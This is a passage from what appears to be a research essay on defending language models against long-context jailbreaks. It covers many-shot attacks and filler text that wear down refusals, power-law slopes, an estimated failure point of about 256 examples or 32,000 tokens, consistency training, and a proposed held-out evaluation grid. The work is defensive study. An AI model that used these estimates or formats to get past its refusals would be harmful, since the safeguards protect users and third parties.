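They plotted the logarithm of the left side of the power law against the logarithm of the number of examples, so a flat line means further examples do no damage. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. It was also flat or slightly positive on two of the three sets of harmful questions. On the third set, it was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate the fine-tuned model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

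They credit the difference from the 2024 result to variety in the training prompts, though the two studies also used different models and data. Half of their adversarial examples used the model's real markers for the user and the assistant, and half used made-up markers that changed from prompt to prompt. They report that without the made-up markers, the training didn't generalise beyond its own examples. One would expect this if a fixed format had become part of the condition for refusing.

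The weak point is that Ackerman and Panickssery tested nothing longer than 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context limit. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 128,000 tokens, so the estimated failure at 32,000 tokens could be checked directly.

How much of this applies to filler is uncertain. In the Bayesian account, a page of Shakespeare is no more likely to come before harmful answers than before harmless ones, so it should leave the odds of a harmful answer unchanged. The account therefore doesn't explain cases where such filler weakens a refusal. Completed question-and-answer exchanges may be an exception, since even harmless ones are mild evidence that the assistant answers whatever it is asked. But the distinction between starting point and rate applies to any added text. If a method raises refusal from 60% to 90% after 16,000 tokens of filler, measuring at that length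 alone can't show whether it slowed the decline or only delayed it by raising the starting point.

### What should still change the answer

Refusal training, like model editing, can teach a model to discount relevant evidence. "How long does it take to work?" is harmless after a page about lawn fertiliser but harmful after a plan to poison a relative. A model trained to answer as though the preceding text weren't there would miss the harm. The trainer therefore has to choose examples that show which text should change an answer and which shouldn't.

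Text on the same subject as a problem isn't necessarily relevant to it. Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics that weren't particularly useful for the problems that followed. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b was 63.5%, almost the same as with Shakespeare, and its reasoning was slightly shorter still. A better criterion for relevance is whether the added text changes the correct answer. Those lemmas shouldn't change it, and neither should most related distractors.

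This gives the trainer two kinds of example. If the added text doesn't change what the right answer is, the model's own answer to the clean prompt can serve as the target, as in BCT. If it does, the clean answer would be the wrong target, so somebody has to write or check a new one, which loses some of the manual work that consistency training saves.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and say their tests weren't exhaustive. Ackerman and Panickssery addressed this risk more carefully. They trained their model on number sequences that it could continue only by using the examples in the prompt, and it did as well as before on a different task that also required using such examples. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. In long harmless conversations, however, two judges preferred the original model's replies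 by more than two to one, apparently mostly for their style.

Training data should include the same filler before both harmful and harmless requests. If long passages of Shakespeare came only before refusals, the model could learn to refuse any request that follows a long passage, including ordinary questions from users with long documents. When the same passages come before both kinds of request, only the request itself indicates whether the model should refuse.

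Compute limits how much variety a trainer can include. Rodionov and colleagues used 8.2 billion tokens and about a day on eight H100 GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and FocuSFT takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Consistency training on refusals could need much less compute. Irpan and colleagues used at most 1,330 examples per model, and adding 16,000 tokens of filler to each would come to about 21 million tokens. A trainer could therefore use many kinds of filler, although each doubling of length at least doubles the compute required.

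### Testing on filler the model has not seen

No training set can contain every kind of filler, so the training must generalise, and existing tests have only partly measured how far it does. Rodionov and colleagues doubled the length but used only kinds of filler that the model had trained on. Huang and colleagues found some improvement on new tasks, and Ackerman and Panickssery tested new harmful questions, but neither group tried foreign scripts, random tokens or padding. The every-token adapters, trained largely on stories, remained effective when the filler was a long book about horses.

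A better evaluation would keep some types and lengths of filler out of training altogether:

| | Used in training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of filler | English prose, computer code, unrelated exchanges | Hindi text, random tokens, padding tokens |
| Length | Up to 16,000 tokens | 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens |
| Position | Before the request | After the request |
| Relevant context | Documents that change the right answer | New documents on other subjects |

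The researchers should change one row at a time before combining them. Otherwise a failure on 128,000 tokens of Hindi could be due to the script or the length. They should also repeat the training with different types of preceding text held out, because success on Hindi after training on English might not carry over to random tokens. Several runs of each version would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

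Each trained model needs to be compared with two others. Comparing it with the original model under the same filler measures how much of the training's effect remains when filler is present. Comparing it with a model trained on the same requests and answers without filler shows whether including filler in training helped or whether extra safety training alone would have done as well.

Three scores would cover the main ways a model can fail: how often it refuses harmful requests after filler, how often it answers harmless requests after the same filler, and how often it changes its answer when the added text gives it good reason to. A model that refuses every long prompt would score low on the second, and one that ignores its context would score low on the third. Plotting the first score against the logarithm of the filler's length would show whether training had slowed the decline in refusals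 or only moved its starting point.
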